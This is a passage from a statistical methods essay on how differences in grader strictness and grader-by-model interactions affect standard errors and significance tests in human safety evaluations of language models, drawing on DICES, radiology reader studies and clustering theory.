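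Unnecessary two-way clustering can make standard errors much too large. In one of their simulations, a treatment depended on two groupings with 100 groups each. When chance determined both parts of the treatment, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.184 and the two-way standard error was 0.185. When chance determined only one part, the standard deviation fell to 0.105, but the two-way standard error was still 0.177, and its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 99.9% of the time.

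Xu and Yap also simulated a case where the two-way standard error is too small. They built a population in which half of the groups mixed people with above-average and below-average treatment effects, then sampled a tenth of the groups of each kind. The standard two-way formula gave 91.6% coverage, compared with 97.6% for the version that doesn't subtract the overlap.

This probably matters little for general strictness, because a strict grader's ratings all tend to err in the same direction, so they have the positive correlation that makes the standard formula safe. Yap (2023), in *Design-Based Multi-Way Clustering*, considers it reasonable to assume such correlation in most applications. The assumption would fit less well for a grader who is strict about medical advice but lenient about insults.

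### Fixed and random graders

Generalizability theory makes a similar distinction between random and fixed facets, where a facet is a source of variation in the scores, such as raters or tasks. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* defines a facet as random if the researcher could exchange the conditions in the study for any other set of the same size, and as fixed if the study already includes all the conditions to which the researcher wants to generalize.

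The theory leaves this choice to the researcher. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, describes an investigator called Smith who must decide which prompts and raters she would accept. Another investigator could decide differently about the same test.

*A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster-level constructs* has an example from TIMSS, an international study of schools. TIMSS draws new schools and teachers every four years but keeps the same four questions for one of its scales. An analyst can treat the questions as a sample of those the study might have asked. But the paper points out that they can also be treated as fixed, in which case the results generalize only to new samples that answer the same questions. An AI developer that tests every new model with the same staff graders is in a similar position, with graders in place of questions.

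Researchers often do not state this choice. According to *CASMA Research Report 51* (2022), they fail to distinguish fixed from random facets more often than people generally acknowledge, which makes many analyses ambiguous.

The choice can change a reported reliability noticeably. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial, uses simulated scores for 120 requests in which English learners ask a professor for more time. The main raters are three language models, each given four versions of the instructions. Three simulated human raters score the same requests. The tutorial reports two reliability coefficients for the models' average scores. The generalizability coefficient measures how consistently the scores rank the requests, and the dependability coefficient also counts differences in strictness as error.

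| Treatment of the three models | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Random: other models could have done the rating | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Fixed: only these three models matter | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Both rows use the same ratings. The three models differ in which requests they rate as more appropriate. These differences are error if the scores are supposed to show how any capable model would rate the requests, but part of the true score if they describe only these three models. Kishore accepts the higher figures only for claims about these three, and asks researchers to state which kind of claim they are making.

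Treating the raters as fixed or as standing for a larger pool has a larger effect on the precision of an average. For the human raters, Kishore estimates a variance of 0.871 between requests, 0.145 between raters' general levels of strictness, and 0.391 for everything else, on a scale from 0 to 5. With the three raters fixed, the average score over all 120 requests has a standard error of √(0.871/120 + 0.391/360), or 0.09. If they stand for a larger pool, the variance also includes 0.145/3, and the standard error rises to 0.24. These figures illustrate how much the choice can matter, but they don't measure how much real graders differ, because Kishore chose the simulation's settings for illustration.

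### Three claims about the same 4%

Suppose fifteen clinicians grade 1,000 responses and find an unsafe rate of 4%. The variances in the earlier example fit a rate of about 25%. At 4%, the total variance of the ratings is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. If the response, noise and grader variances keep the same proportions as in that example, they are about 0.018, 0.018 and 0.002.

| Claim | Variance terms | Standard error | 95% margin |
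|---|---|---|---|
| "This panel judged 4% of responses unsafe" | Response and noise | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| "Clinicians would judge 4% unsafe" | Response, noise and differences between clinicians | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| "The public would judge 4% unsafe" | Response, noise and differences between members of the public | Unknown | Unknown |

Read literally, the first claim is a record of what happened and has no sampling error. But evaluators usually also want it to cover other responses the model might have given to similar prompts, so they need the response and noise terms. They can leave out the grader term because the panel stays the same.

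The second claim needs the grader term as well, since fifteen other clinicians could have given a different rate. It also needs a definition of "clinicians", because the grader variance may be small among psychiatrists trained with the same rubric and much larger among all the doctors in a country.

Some evaluators may want to generalize only to a limited pool, such as a contractor's 60 clinicians. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* lists "finite random" facets as a third category alongside fixed and random ones. If the evaluator draws 15 of the 60 at random, they observe a quarter of the pool, so the grader term shrinks by a quarter. Xu and Yap use the same factor, one minus the share of groups sampled. The standard error falls from 1.3 to 1.1 points. It would be 0.8 with a pool of 20, and 0.5 if the whole pool took part.

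The third claim needs ratings from the public. Clinicians' ratings can't show how much members of the public differ from each other, or whether the public is stricter than clinicians on average. No standard error accounts for the bias that such a difference in strictness would cause.

Evaluators who hire laypeople still have to decide whom those laypeople represent. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, treats its raters as a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. This is a modelling assumption, since nobody can sample from an infinite universe.

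### Whether a hired panel can represent anyone else

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone is interested in the first claim. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough cares little about the opinions of fifteen people the developer happened to hire. A reader who sees "4% unsafe" in a safety report will probably take it to mean that competent judges, or people in general, would find 4% of the responses unsafe. A margin of one point is correct for the panel but misleading for that reader.

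Suppose a regulator compares two developers that each use their own fifteen clinicians, and their models have unsafe rates of 4% and 6%. If the table's standard errors apply to both, the gap is nearly three standard errors when the regulator treats the panels as fixed, but only just over one when it treats them as samples of clinicians. The first calculation shows that the two panels gave different verdicts, but that could happen even if the models don't differ, because one panel may be stricter.

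Defenders of the fixed-panel view can reply that the wider interval isn't justified either. Developers hire people who are available, accept the pay and pass a screening test. They rarely draw graders at random from a list of all clinicians. A random-effects model treats the panel as a random sample, so an evaluator who uses the model to generalize to all clinicians claims more than the recruitment supports.

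The sociologist Lucas (2013), in *An inconvenient dataset*, makes this argument about multilevel models, which are random-effects models for grouped data. One of his examples is a US study that sampled middle schools and then pupils within them. Researchers later grouped the same pupils by high school and fitted multilevel models. But the high schools were the ones these pupils went on to attend, not a random sample of American high schools. The true value for all high schools depends partly on schools the sample could not have reached, and the data contain no information about those schools. Lucas concludes that the model estimates the wrong quantity, so its standard error doesn't measure uncertainty about the right one.

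Some researchers assume that groups are exchangeable, which lets a model use information from one group to improve its estimate for another. Lucas thinks that using information this way still depends on proper sampling.

His simulations support only part of the argument. In 5,000 samples that imitated the school study, the estimated effect of a high-school characteristic averaged 0.14 when the true value was 0.20. But the intercept, which is the closest equivalent to a headline rate, averaged 20.03 when the true value was 20.00. Its standard error averaged 0.22, the same as the standard deviation of the estimates.

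This is only partly reassuring for evaluators. Lucas assigned the high schools' effects at random, so the effects of sampled schools didn't differ systematically from those of other schools. But clinicians who accept paid grading work may well differ from those who don't.

The reply therefore undermines the broader claim more than it supports the narrow interval. If the panel isn't a random sample, there is usually more uncertainty about what clinicians in general would say. The margin of 2.5 points is best read as applying to clinicians like those the developer hired, and it is probably a minimum for clinicians in general. An evaluator who publishes it should also explain how they recruited the graders. If they draw the graders at random from a defined list, such as the contractor's 60 clinicians, they can make a claim about everyone on that list without this assumption.

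### Parties help cause the outcome

Coalition governments appear to need a correction, even though the parties in Rosche's data are the ones that actually governed and aren't obviously a sample from some larger pool. Rosche studied the effect of a party's dependence on members' contributions. A party brings this characteristic into every coalition it joins, so governments that share a party also share part of the "treatment".

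Abadie and colleagues explain that clustering is necessary when everyone in a group gets the same treatment, even if the sample itself is random. As an example, they use the same census data to compare earnings in states where at least 55% of residents had attended college with earnings elsewhere. Everyone in a state has the same treatment, and clustering by state raises the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0312. A correction for shared parties can be justified in a similar way, without assuming that the parties are a random draw. Estimating a single unsafe rate involves no treatment, so in this framework only the sampling of graders can justify a correction for them.

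Parties also help cause the outcome that political scientists want to explain. If a coalition had included a different party, it might have lasted longer. Graders are part of the measuring instrument, so a different grader might change a response's score but not how dangerous the response is. Differences between parties therefore help explain why governments fall, while differences between graders matter only when evaluators want their result to hold for other graders too.

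## How much graders differ, and what tracking them does to significance tests

If evaluators want their result to hold for other graders, the size of the correction depends on how much graders differ. The examples so far use an assumed standard deviation of ten percentage points in graders' unsafe rates. The measured values below range from two or three points, for three researchers on the same project, to about eighteen, for the diverse crowd that graded DICES.

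### Strictness in DICES

DICES is an unusually good source because so many people graded the same conversations. Testers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe behaviour in at most five turns, and the graders judged its last reply. For the smaller set of 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues recruited graders in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from twelve groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, grading all 350 took almost twelve hours.

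The larger set, in which graders overlap, combines two rounds of 96 people each. Thirteen people took part in both rounds, and a typical grader rated about a third of the conversations in a round. A strict grader is harder to recognise in this set because a grader's high unsafe rate could also come from rating a worse batch of conversations.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, separated these two explanations with a cross-classified model of both sets. After removing unreliable graders, they had 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people. In the model, each rating reflects a hidden level of perceived risk:

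perceived risk = grader effect + conversation effect + noise

A rating is "unsafe" if this sum passes an upper threshold, "unsure" if it passes only a lower one, and "safe" otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 by definition, which sets the scale for the other two parts.

The paper prints the standard deviations as exponentials. (One "correlation" appears as 1.013, but a correlation can't exceed 1.) Taking logarithms gives standard deviations of 0.85 for graders and 0.89 for conversations. Graders then account for 28% of the variation in perceived risk, almost as much as conversations at 32%, and noise accounts for the other 40%. Homan and colleagues report that graders and conversations together explain 59%, close to the 60% from this reading.

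These figures also imply that a grader of average strictness would call about 24% of the conversations unsafe. A grader one standard deviation stricter would call 47% unsafe, and one a standard deviation more lenient would call 9% unsafe. Across the pool, graders' unsafe rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

That is nearly twice the ten points assumed earlier. If an evaluation had 1,000 responses, three ratings each, fifteen graders and variances like those in DICES, its true standard error would be about 4.8 points, but the usual formula would give 0.9. The usual 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 30% of the time. Even the smaller half of DICES, with 104 graders left after quality checks, would have a standard error of about two points, eight times what you would get by treating its 36,400 ratings as independent.

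Recruiting a balanced panel would not remove most of this variation. When the model also included race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection, the grader standard deviation was still 0.81. The comparison is rough, because 44 graders gave no race or ethnicity and the fuller model probably left them out. But graders with the same background clearly differed a lot.

Graders differed mostly in general strictness. In a related model, their overall level had a standard deviation of 0.88. They differed much less in how strongly they reacted to more harmful conversations, by roughly 0.2 from benign to extreme. This supports the assumption that a strict grader is strict across responses, at least with respect to severity.

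Eighteen points may still be too high for a typical safety evaluation. Aroyo and colleagues chose the graders for their diversity, and the rule that a single "Yes" makes a conversation unsafe magnifies small differences between graders. Suppose one grader says "Yes" to each of 16 questions 1% of the time and another 3% of the time. If the answers were independent, the first would call 15% of conversations unsafe and the second 39%. Real answers are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but a single overall question would probably still produce less variation than this rule does.

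The quality checks work in the opposite direction, because unusually frequent disagreement with other graders was one reason for examining a grader's work and possibly removing it. If some of the graders removed were careful but had unusual standards, the published data understate how much graders differ. A panel of experts might vary less, but its average might differ from the crowd's. In DICES, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority for 34% of the smaller set.

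### Three graders and 76 "unsafe" responses

A much smaller study suggests how much close colleagues can differ. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for making language models both safe and informative, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 152 responses, half of which GPT-4o had called safe and half unsafe.

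| Grader | Relabelled "safe" (of 76 the judge called unsafe) | Relabelled "unsafe" (of 76 the judge called safe) | Resulting unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 46.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 46.7% |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 42.1% |

On average, the graders changed 11.8% of the judge's unsafe labels to safe (the paper reports 11.33%, which doesn't match its own counts). Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the judge is stricter than people. But the third grader changed twice as many of these labels as the first and three times as many as the second.

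Chance could explain some of this spread. If all three graders had the same 11.8% probability of relabelling each response, and decided independently, the counts would have a standard deviation of 2.8, but the observed standard deviation is 5.3. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so graders with equal standards would produce a spread at least this large about 3% of the time.

That test treats the three sets of decisions as independent, although the graders apparently judged the same responses. Cochran's Q test suits repeated judgements like these, but it requires knowing which responses each grader relabelled, and the paper gives only totals. Those totals still limit the p-value to between about 0.0002, if the graders' choices overlapped as much as possible, and about 0.045, if no two graders relabelled the same response. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences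 between these graders, though three graders are too few to show how much a larger pool would vary.

The effect on the headline rate is modest. The three unsafe rates in the last column have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, including chance variation. The judge had rated half of the sampled responses safe, and the graders rarely disputed those ratings. The third grader also changed labels in both directions, and these changes partly cancelled out.

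In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. The reliability of a single accuracy rating was 0.00 in a model without grader effects and 0.30 in a model with them. The researchers attribute the difference to strict and lenient graders.

This explanation is doubtful. Both coefficients divide the variance between conversations by the total variance of a rating. Leaving out grader effects should move their variance into the noise without changing the total, so the two coefficients should be close when conversations are randomly assigned. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that also ignores who gave each rating, was 0.28. The zero more likely comes from a model that failed to fit, so it doesn't measure how much these graders differed.

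### Significance tests with and without grader identities

Pandita and colleagues tested how much grader differences matter when evaluators compare two models. They used ratings from three datasets:

- the fully crossed half of DICES
- a Stanford collection of 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people rated for toxicity in batches of 20
- D3code, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness

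The comparison used two simulated models, A and B. In each round, the researchers drew a set of items and a panel of graders, whose ratings became the reference. A second panel's ratings of the same items stood for model A, and a third panel's ratings, with between 10% and 40% of them randomly changed, stood for model B. This made model B worse by construction, so a sufficiently sensitive test should find that it agrees less with the reference. To get a p-value, the researchers compared the gap between A and B with the gaps they got after randomly mixing the two sets of ratings. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

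They drew the panels in three ways. The tracked method is the pigeonhole bootstrap, which keeps one set of graders for all the chosen items. The untracked method draws new graders for every item. The batch method draws batches of comments, then comments within each batch, and then one set of graders for the whole batch.

Eight metrics measured agreement with the reference. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 compared the most common verdict on each item, and the other four compared the full split of ratings. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the two splits, and "wins" counts the items on which one model comes closer to the reference. Kullback–Leibler divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance are standard measures of the difference between distributions.

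With 5,000 DICES ratings and 30% of model B's ratings changed, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with tracking graders and 0.019 without it. On the toxicity data, accuracy reached significance at 500 ratings without tracking and at 2,500 with the batch method. The next table shows the smallest number of ratings that gave a p-value below 0.05 when the researchers changed only 20% of model B's ratings.

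| Metric | DICES, untracked | DICES, tracked | Toxicity, untracked | Toxicity, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25,000 | none | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 50,000 | none | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Recall | 10,000 | none | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| F1 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Wins | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 10,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
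| Jensen–Shannon distance | 2,500 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,500 |

"None" means that no total up to 50,000 ratings was enough. Tracking graders never reduced the number of ratings needed, and for majority verdicts on DICES it increased it greatly. D3code appears only in tests that didn't track graders, so it provides no evidence about the effect of tracking.

At 30% noise, tracking graders made less difference for DICES. Seven of the eight metrics needed the same number of ratings with and without tracking, and only their p-values changed. With 1,000 repetitions, a p-value near 0.04 is uncertain by roughly 0.006. The p-value for accuracy changed by much more than that. The other six changed by 0.009 to 0.012, which would be weak evidence for any one metric, but all six changed in the same direction.

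The fivefold increase on the toxicity data is also imprecise, because the researchers tested only a few totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. If 500 ratings were enough without batches but 250 were not, the requirement lay between those two totals. The requirement with batches lay between 1,000 and 2,500. The true increase could therefore be anything from about twofold to tenfold.

Some of that increase may not come from graders. The batch method draws 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20, so it typically includes only about 13 different ones. The untracked method draws from more than 100,000 comments and rarely repeats any. Repetition alone nearly doubles the variance that comes from the choice of comments. The two DICES methods draw conversations in the same way, so comparing them is a cleaner test of tracking graders.

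### Whether the larger p-value is the right one

Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring grader identities makes p-values too small. This fits the arithmetic of shared graders, but their simulations don't prove it. Model B was worse in every comparison, so a small p-value led to the correct verdict. To show that the p-values are too small, they would have to compare two equally good models many times and count the false positives. Their noise levels started at 10%, so they never compared equally good models.

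In an earlier study from the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) interpreted small p-values the opposite way. They also compared simulated models that were built to differ, but they considered their bootstrap better than a simpler one because its p-values were smaller, and so closer to the correct value of zero. Which interpretation is right depends on how often each test gives false alarms. The case for tracking graders therefore rests mainly on the theory and on simulations that counted false alarms, such as the one by Cameron and colleagues.

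It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to a safety evaluation. The simulated models are panels of people with some of their ratings changed, and the metrics measure how closely one panel matches another. An unsafe rate instead measures how often graders object to a model's responses. The DICES result therefore doesn't show that 5,000 ratings are enough to compare two models' unsafe rates, or that tracking graders would roughly double the p-value.

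Pandita and colleagues also did not test overlapping graders, the arrangement most relevant here. They did not use the half of DICES that has them, and they note that sparse or overlapping designs may need further adaptation of their methods. A useful next test would be to apply the pigeonhole bootstrap to that half, with pairs of equally good models as well as unequal ones.

### Ratings per response and the number of graders

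Before they tracked graders, Homan and colleagues had studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. An evaluator with 2,500 ratings, for example, could collect one on each of 2,500 items or 100 on each of 25. In simulations fitted to real datasets, they found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to get a significant difference in mean absolute error. Fewer items with more ratings each worked better for that metric, while more items worked better for wins.

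*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to categorical ratings, such as safe or unsafe. Across five datasets, adding ratings per item again helped more than adding items, and 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough if each item had more than ten. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents the problem to a wider audience as a trade-off between the number of items and the number of raters per item.

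This trade-off leaves out the number of graders. Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, which they explain is valid if, for example, each grader rates at most one item. With 1,000 items and 25 ratings each, that would take 25,000 graders. If 25 graders rated everything instead, each item would still get 25 ratings, but each grader's strictness would affect all 1,000 items.

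In the tracked DICES tests, the number of ratings per conversation rises with the number of graders because every grader on a panel rates every conversation. A test with 40 ratings per conversation has a panel of 40, and a test with 100 has a panel of 100, though the same person can be drawn more than once. The tests therefore can't show whether the benefit came from more ratings of each conversation or from more people.

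The toxicity data have only five ratings per comment but 17,280 graders. If those graders differed as much as the ones in DICES and shared the work equally, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to the standard error of an overall rate. The 104 graders in the smaller part of DICES would add 1.8 points, even though each conversation there has about twenty times as many ratings as a toxicity comment.

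The next table separates the two quantities for an unsafe rate, using the variances implied by DICES and 3,000 ratings split equally among the graders. The entries are true standard errors in percentage points.

| How the ratings are divided | 15 graders | 150 graders | 3,000 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 responses, 3 ratings each | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 200 responses, 15 ratings each | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

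With fifteen graders, it hardly matters how the evaluator divides the ratings. More graders reduce the error in both rows, and the error is always smaller in the first row. The earlier studies often favoured more ratings per item, but they measured mean absolute error, which compares two panels item by item. When each item has only a few ratings, chance differences between the panels hide a small real difference between the models. An unsafe rate averages over all the items, so chance errors on individual responses largely cancel out.

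In their analysis of DICES, Homan and colleagues recommend large pools of graders. If that costs too much, they suggest giving each person fewer items and having more people rate each item. When estimating an unsafe rate, most of the benefit comes from giving each person fewer items.

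## When two models are compared by the same graders

An evaluator needs many graders to estimate one model's unsafe rate precisely, but far fewer to compare two models. If the same people grade both models, a strict grader raises both unsafe rates by about the same amount, and most of that error disappears when we subtract one rate from the other. The remaining grader error comes from people who are harsher on one model than on the other.

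### The variance of a difference

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the same fifteen graders judge both sets of responses in equal shares. Each rating is then

rating = model's average + response effect + u_j + v_jm + noise

Here u_j is the general strictness of grader j, and v_jm, the grader-by-model interaction, is how much harsher that grader is on model m in particular. For example, a grader who dislikes long warnings may be harsher on a model that adds them to every answer.

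Each u_j has the same weight in both unsafe rates, so it cancels in the difference. The interactions don't cancel, because a grader has a different one for each model. With N prompts and J graders,

variance of the difference = prompt variance/N + 2 × interaction variance/J

The prompt variance describes the difference between the two models' scores on the same prompt, including noise.

In this example the prompt variance is 0.12, which matches the variances used earlier if the two models' scores correlate at 0.5. The interaction variance is 0.001 per model, so the gap a typical grader sees between the models differs from the pool's average gap by about 4.5 percentage points (√0.002).

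| Graders | Variance of the difference | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.12/1,000 | 0.011 | 2.1 points |
| Same 15 for both models | 0.12/1,000 + 2 × 0.001/15 | 0.016 | 3.1 points |
| Separate panels of 15 | 0.12/1,000 + 2 × (0.01 + 0.001)/15 | 0.040 | 7.8 points |

When the same graders score both models, a confidence interval computed without accounting for the graders contains the true difference between the models about 82% of the time. That is much better than the 56% coverage for a single model's rate.

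An analyst can also overestimate the standard error of the difference by treating the two models' unsafe rates as independent. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.029 once it includes grader differences, so combining them this way gives 0.041, about 2.6 times too large. Allowing for shared graders therefore increases the standard error of a single rate but reduces that of this comparison.

### The same reversal in a study of health insurance

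Hoshino and Nakakita found this reversal in real data in *Shared-Donor Inference for Fixed-Set Heterogeneity in Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* (2026). They studied 18 US jurisdictions that in 2014 expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They estimated the effect on the share of low-income adults without insurance by comparing each jurisdiction with a weighted average of states that had not expanded the programme. The same comparison states, called donors, appear in many of these averages, so an error in one donor's figures shifts many estimates.

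| Result | Estimate | Standard error ignoring correlations | Standard error including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, in percentage points | −6.34 | 0.458 | 0.843 |
| Change in the effect per standard deviation of the initial uninsured rate | −5.93 | 0.439 | 0.274 |

Shared errors nearly double the standard error of the average, which is a level, like an unsafe rate. The second result compares jurisdictions with high and low initial uninsured rates, so an error that affects them all equally cancels out. Some error remains if a donor has more weight in one kind of jurisdiction than in the other. The same problem occurs when a grader does more of the work for one model than for the other.

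### Graders who favour one model

A small interaction can still determine the outcome of a comparison. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three Bangla speakers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but these differences in strictness cancel when we compare models because every rater judged every model on every sentence.

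The paper's analysis of variance implies a variance of about 0.57 for general strictness and 0.07 for the interaction. The standard error for the difference between two models is about 0.04 ignoring the interaction and 0.22 including it. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. A test that treated sentences as the only source of error found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, while one that treated raters as the unit of replication found none.

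Part of the interaction came from output length. One rater gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference. The models averaged between 2.6 and 5 emojis per sentence, so the first rater's preference could separate two models by about 0.8 points. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Emoji ratings probably depend more on taste than safety ratings do, and three raters give only a rough estimate of the interaction variance.

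Graders who differ little in general strictness can still differ in which model they favor, which is a grader-by-model interaction. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), the estimated variance between graders was 0.0014, compared with an error variance of 2.80. The analysis gave each grader a single intercept, which measures general strictness but not a preference for one model's code.

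An interaction can also arise when no grader prefers either model. In the statistical model that Homan and colleagues fitted to DICES, a grader of average strictness calls 24% of conversations unsafe. Suppose a second chatbot's replies seem less risky, and this grader calls 14% of them unsafe, a gap of 10 points. For a grader one standard deviation stricter, the rate would fall from 47% to 33%, a gap of 14 points. For one a standard deviation more lenient, it would fall from 9% to 4%, a gap of 5 points. The gaps differ even though all three graders see the same reduction in risk. Across all graders, the gaps would have a standard deviation of about four points, close to the 4.5 in the main example.

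Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, distinguishes two imaging tests with equal average accuracy from two tests that are identical in every respect. Similarly, two models can have equal unsafe rates even though individual graders disagree about which is safer, which is a grader-by-model interaction. A simulation that uses two identical models has no such interaction, so it can't show the harm from leaving the interaction out when calculating error bars.

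### Last year's published score

Evaluators often compare a new model's score with an older model's published score. Miller explains that an analyst can test the difference using a combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This works only if the two standard errors account for everything that changed between the evaluations, and the usual ones don't account for a change of graders.

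In the example, the usual standard error is 0.011 for each model, which gives 0.016 for the difference. If a new panel of fifteen grades the second model, the true standard error of the difference is 0.040, even if the prompts are the same. Two equally safe models would therefore appear significantly different about 44% of the time. Pairing the scores by prompt would raise this to nearly 60%, because it narrows the interval without removing any of the error from the change of graders.

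Replacing only part of the panel causes a smaller version of the problem. General strictness now adds

grader variance × sum of (share of model 1's ratings − share of model 2's ratings)²

where the sum runs over everyone who graded either model. The next table assumes that the graders who stay keep the same standards.

| Graders replaced | True standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.016 |
| 1 of 15 | 0.018 |
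| 5 of 15 | 0.026 |
| All 15 | 0.040 |

The best remedy is to keep the old model's responses and have the new panel grade them again. Regrading even a sample helps. If the new panel regraded 200 old responses and the evaluators compared the models on those prompts alone, the standard error would be about 0.027, compared with 0.040 using last year's ratings of all 1,000.

### Who grades which response

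A grader's general strictness cancels out of the comparison whenever each grader does the same share of the work for both models, even if they judge the models on different prompts. Having the same graders judge both responses to a prompt also cancels strictness about a particular subject, such as medical advice.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured the value of both steps for machine translation. They simulated many smaller studies from nearly 140,000 ratings they had collected from professional translators. They measured stability by how often all the significant differences in one study had the same direction in another. Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system made rankings much more stable than unrestricted assignment. Giving a rater every system's translation of the same document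 was generally better still, and for English–German it roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment.

Riley and colleagues also found that one rating per item was better than two when the total number of ratings was fixed. They caution that they studied only rankings, not how to measure the absolute quality of a single system.

Graders don't have to see every prompt. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) includes a design for medical images in which each reader sees only some cases but reads those cases under both methods. All readers have the same workload, and every case has the same number of readers. An evaluator with overlapping graders could use the same design, with prompts in place of cases and models in place of methods.

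### Radiologists who read the same cases twice

Radiologists have long used such comparisons to decide whether one kind of scan reveals disease better than another. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published one standard method of analysis in 1992, and Obuchowski and Rockette published another in 1995. The earlier method uses the jackknife to calculate how much each case contributes to each reader's accuracy, then analyses those contributions. The later method analyses a single accuracy figure for each reader and scan type, allowing for correlations between figures based on the same cases. *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues, 2005) showed that the two give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance method and degrees of freedom.

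Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out how reader and case variation combine. With r readers who each read every case under both methods, their equations give

variance of the difference = 2 × interaction variance/r + 2 × (C₂ − C₃) + 2 × (E − C₁ − C₂ + C₃)/r

E is the error variance in one reader's accuracy figure, which comes from the choice of cases and from the reader's own inconsistency. The C's are covariances between these errors:

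- C₁ is for one reader using different methods.
- C₂ is for different readers using the same method.
- C₃ is for different readers using different methods.

Adding readers reduces the first and last terms, and adding cases reduces the second and last, so only more readers can reduce the first, which is the interaction term. The variance in readers' general accuracy cancels, so it does not appear.

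Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They used its data to plan a new study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy. With five radiologists, the new study would need 213 cases for its conclusion to generalize to other radiologists, but only 126 if the conclusion applied just to those five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not be enough to generalize.

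The study would need eight readers and 134 cases if the same readers assessed both methods. With separate readers, it would need ten for each method and 135 cases. Separate panels increase the number of people needed much more in the grading example, where each panel would need about 165 people to match the precision of one shared panel of fifteen. One likely reason is that the radiologists' accuracy is measured as the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. A reader who finds every scan a little more suspicious can still rank the cases in the same order, so this measure removes much of the effect of strictness.

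Sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader flags, is closer to an unsafe rate because it too depends on how readily the reader flags anything. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* (Gennaro, Baldan and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivity for four radiologists who read images from 461 women, 119 of whom had cancer. The radiologists read images similar to an ordinary mammogram, then images enhanced with a contrast agent.

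| Reader | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, enhanced | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 89.1% | 15.2 points |
| 2 | 57.1% | 73.9% | 16.8 points |
| 3 | 68.9% | 84.9% | 16.0 points |
| 4 | 75.6% | 84.0% | 8.4 points |

The standard deviation across readers is 8.4 points for sensitivity on ordinary images, but only 3.9 points for the gain. With these four readers, that gives the average gain a standard error of 1.9 points. If a separate group of four had read each kind of image, differences between readers would have given a standard error of about 5.3 points.

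Gennaro and colleagues did use a separate group of four readers for breast MRI. Sensitivity was 3.2 points lower with enhanced mammography than with MRI, with a 95% interval from 13.9 points lower to 7.6 points higher. That interval is too wide to rule out a loss larger than the five points they had set as acceptable. The result was clearer for the accuracy measure based on ranking cases, where the difference was 0.004, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.041.

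Pathologists show a similar pattern. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, sixteen pathologists diagnosed cases both under a microscope and from digital images. None lost more than about four percentage points of accuracy by switching to digital images, and the change in accuracy was typically smaller than the differences between pathologists using microscopes.

### Blinding and order

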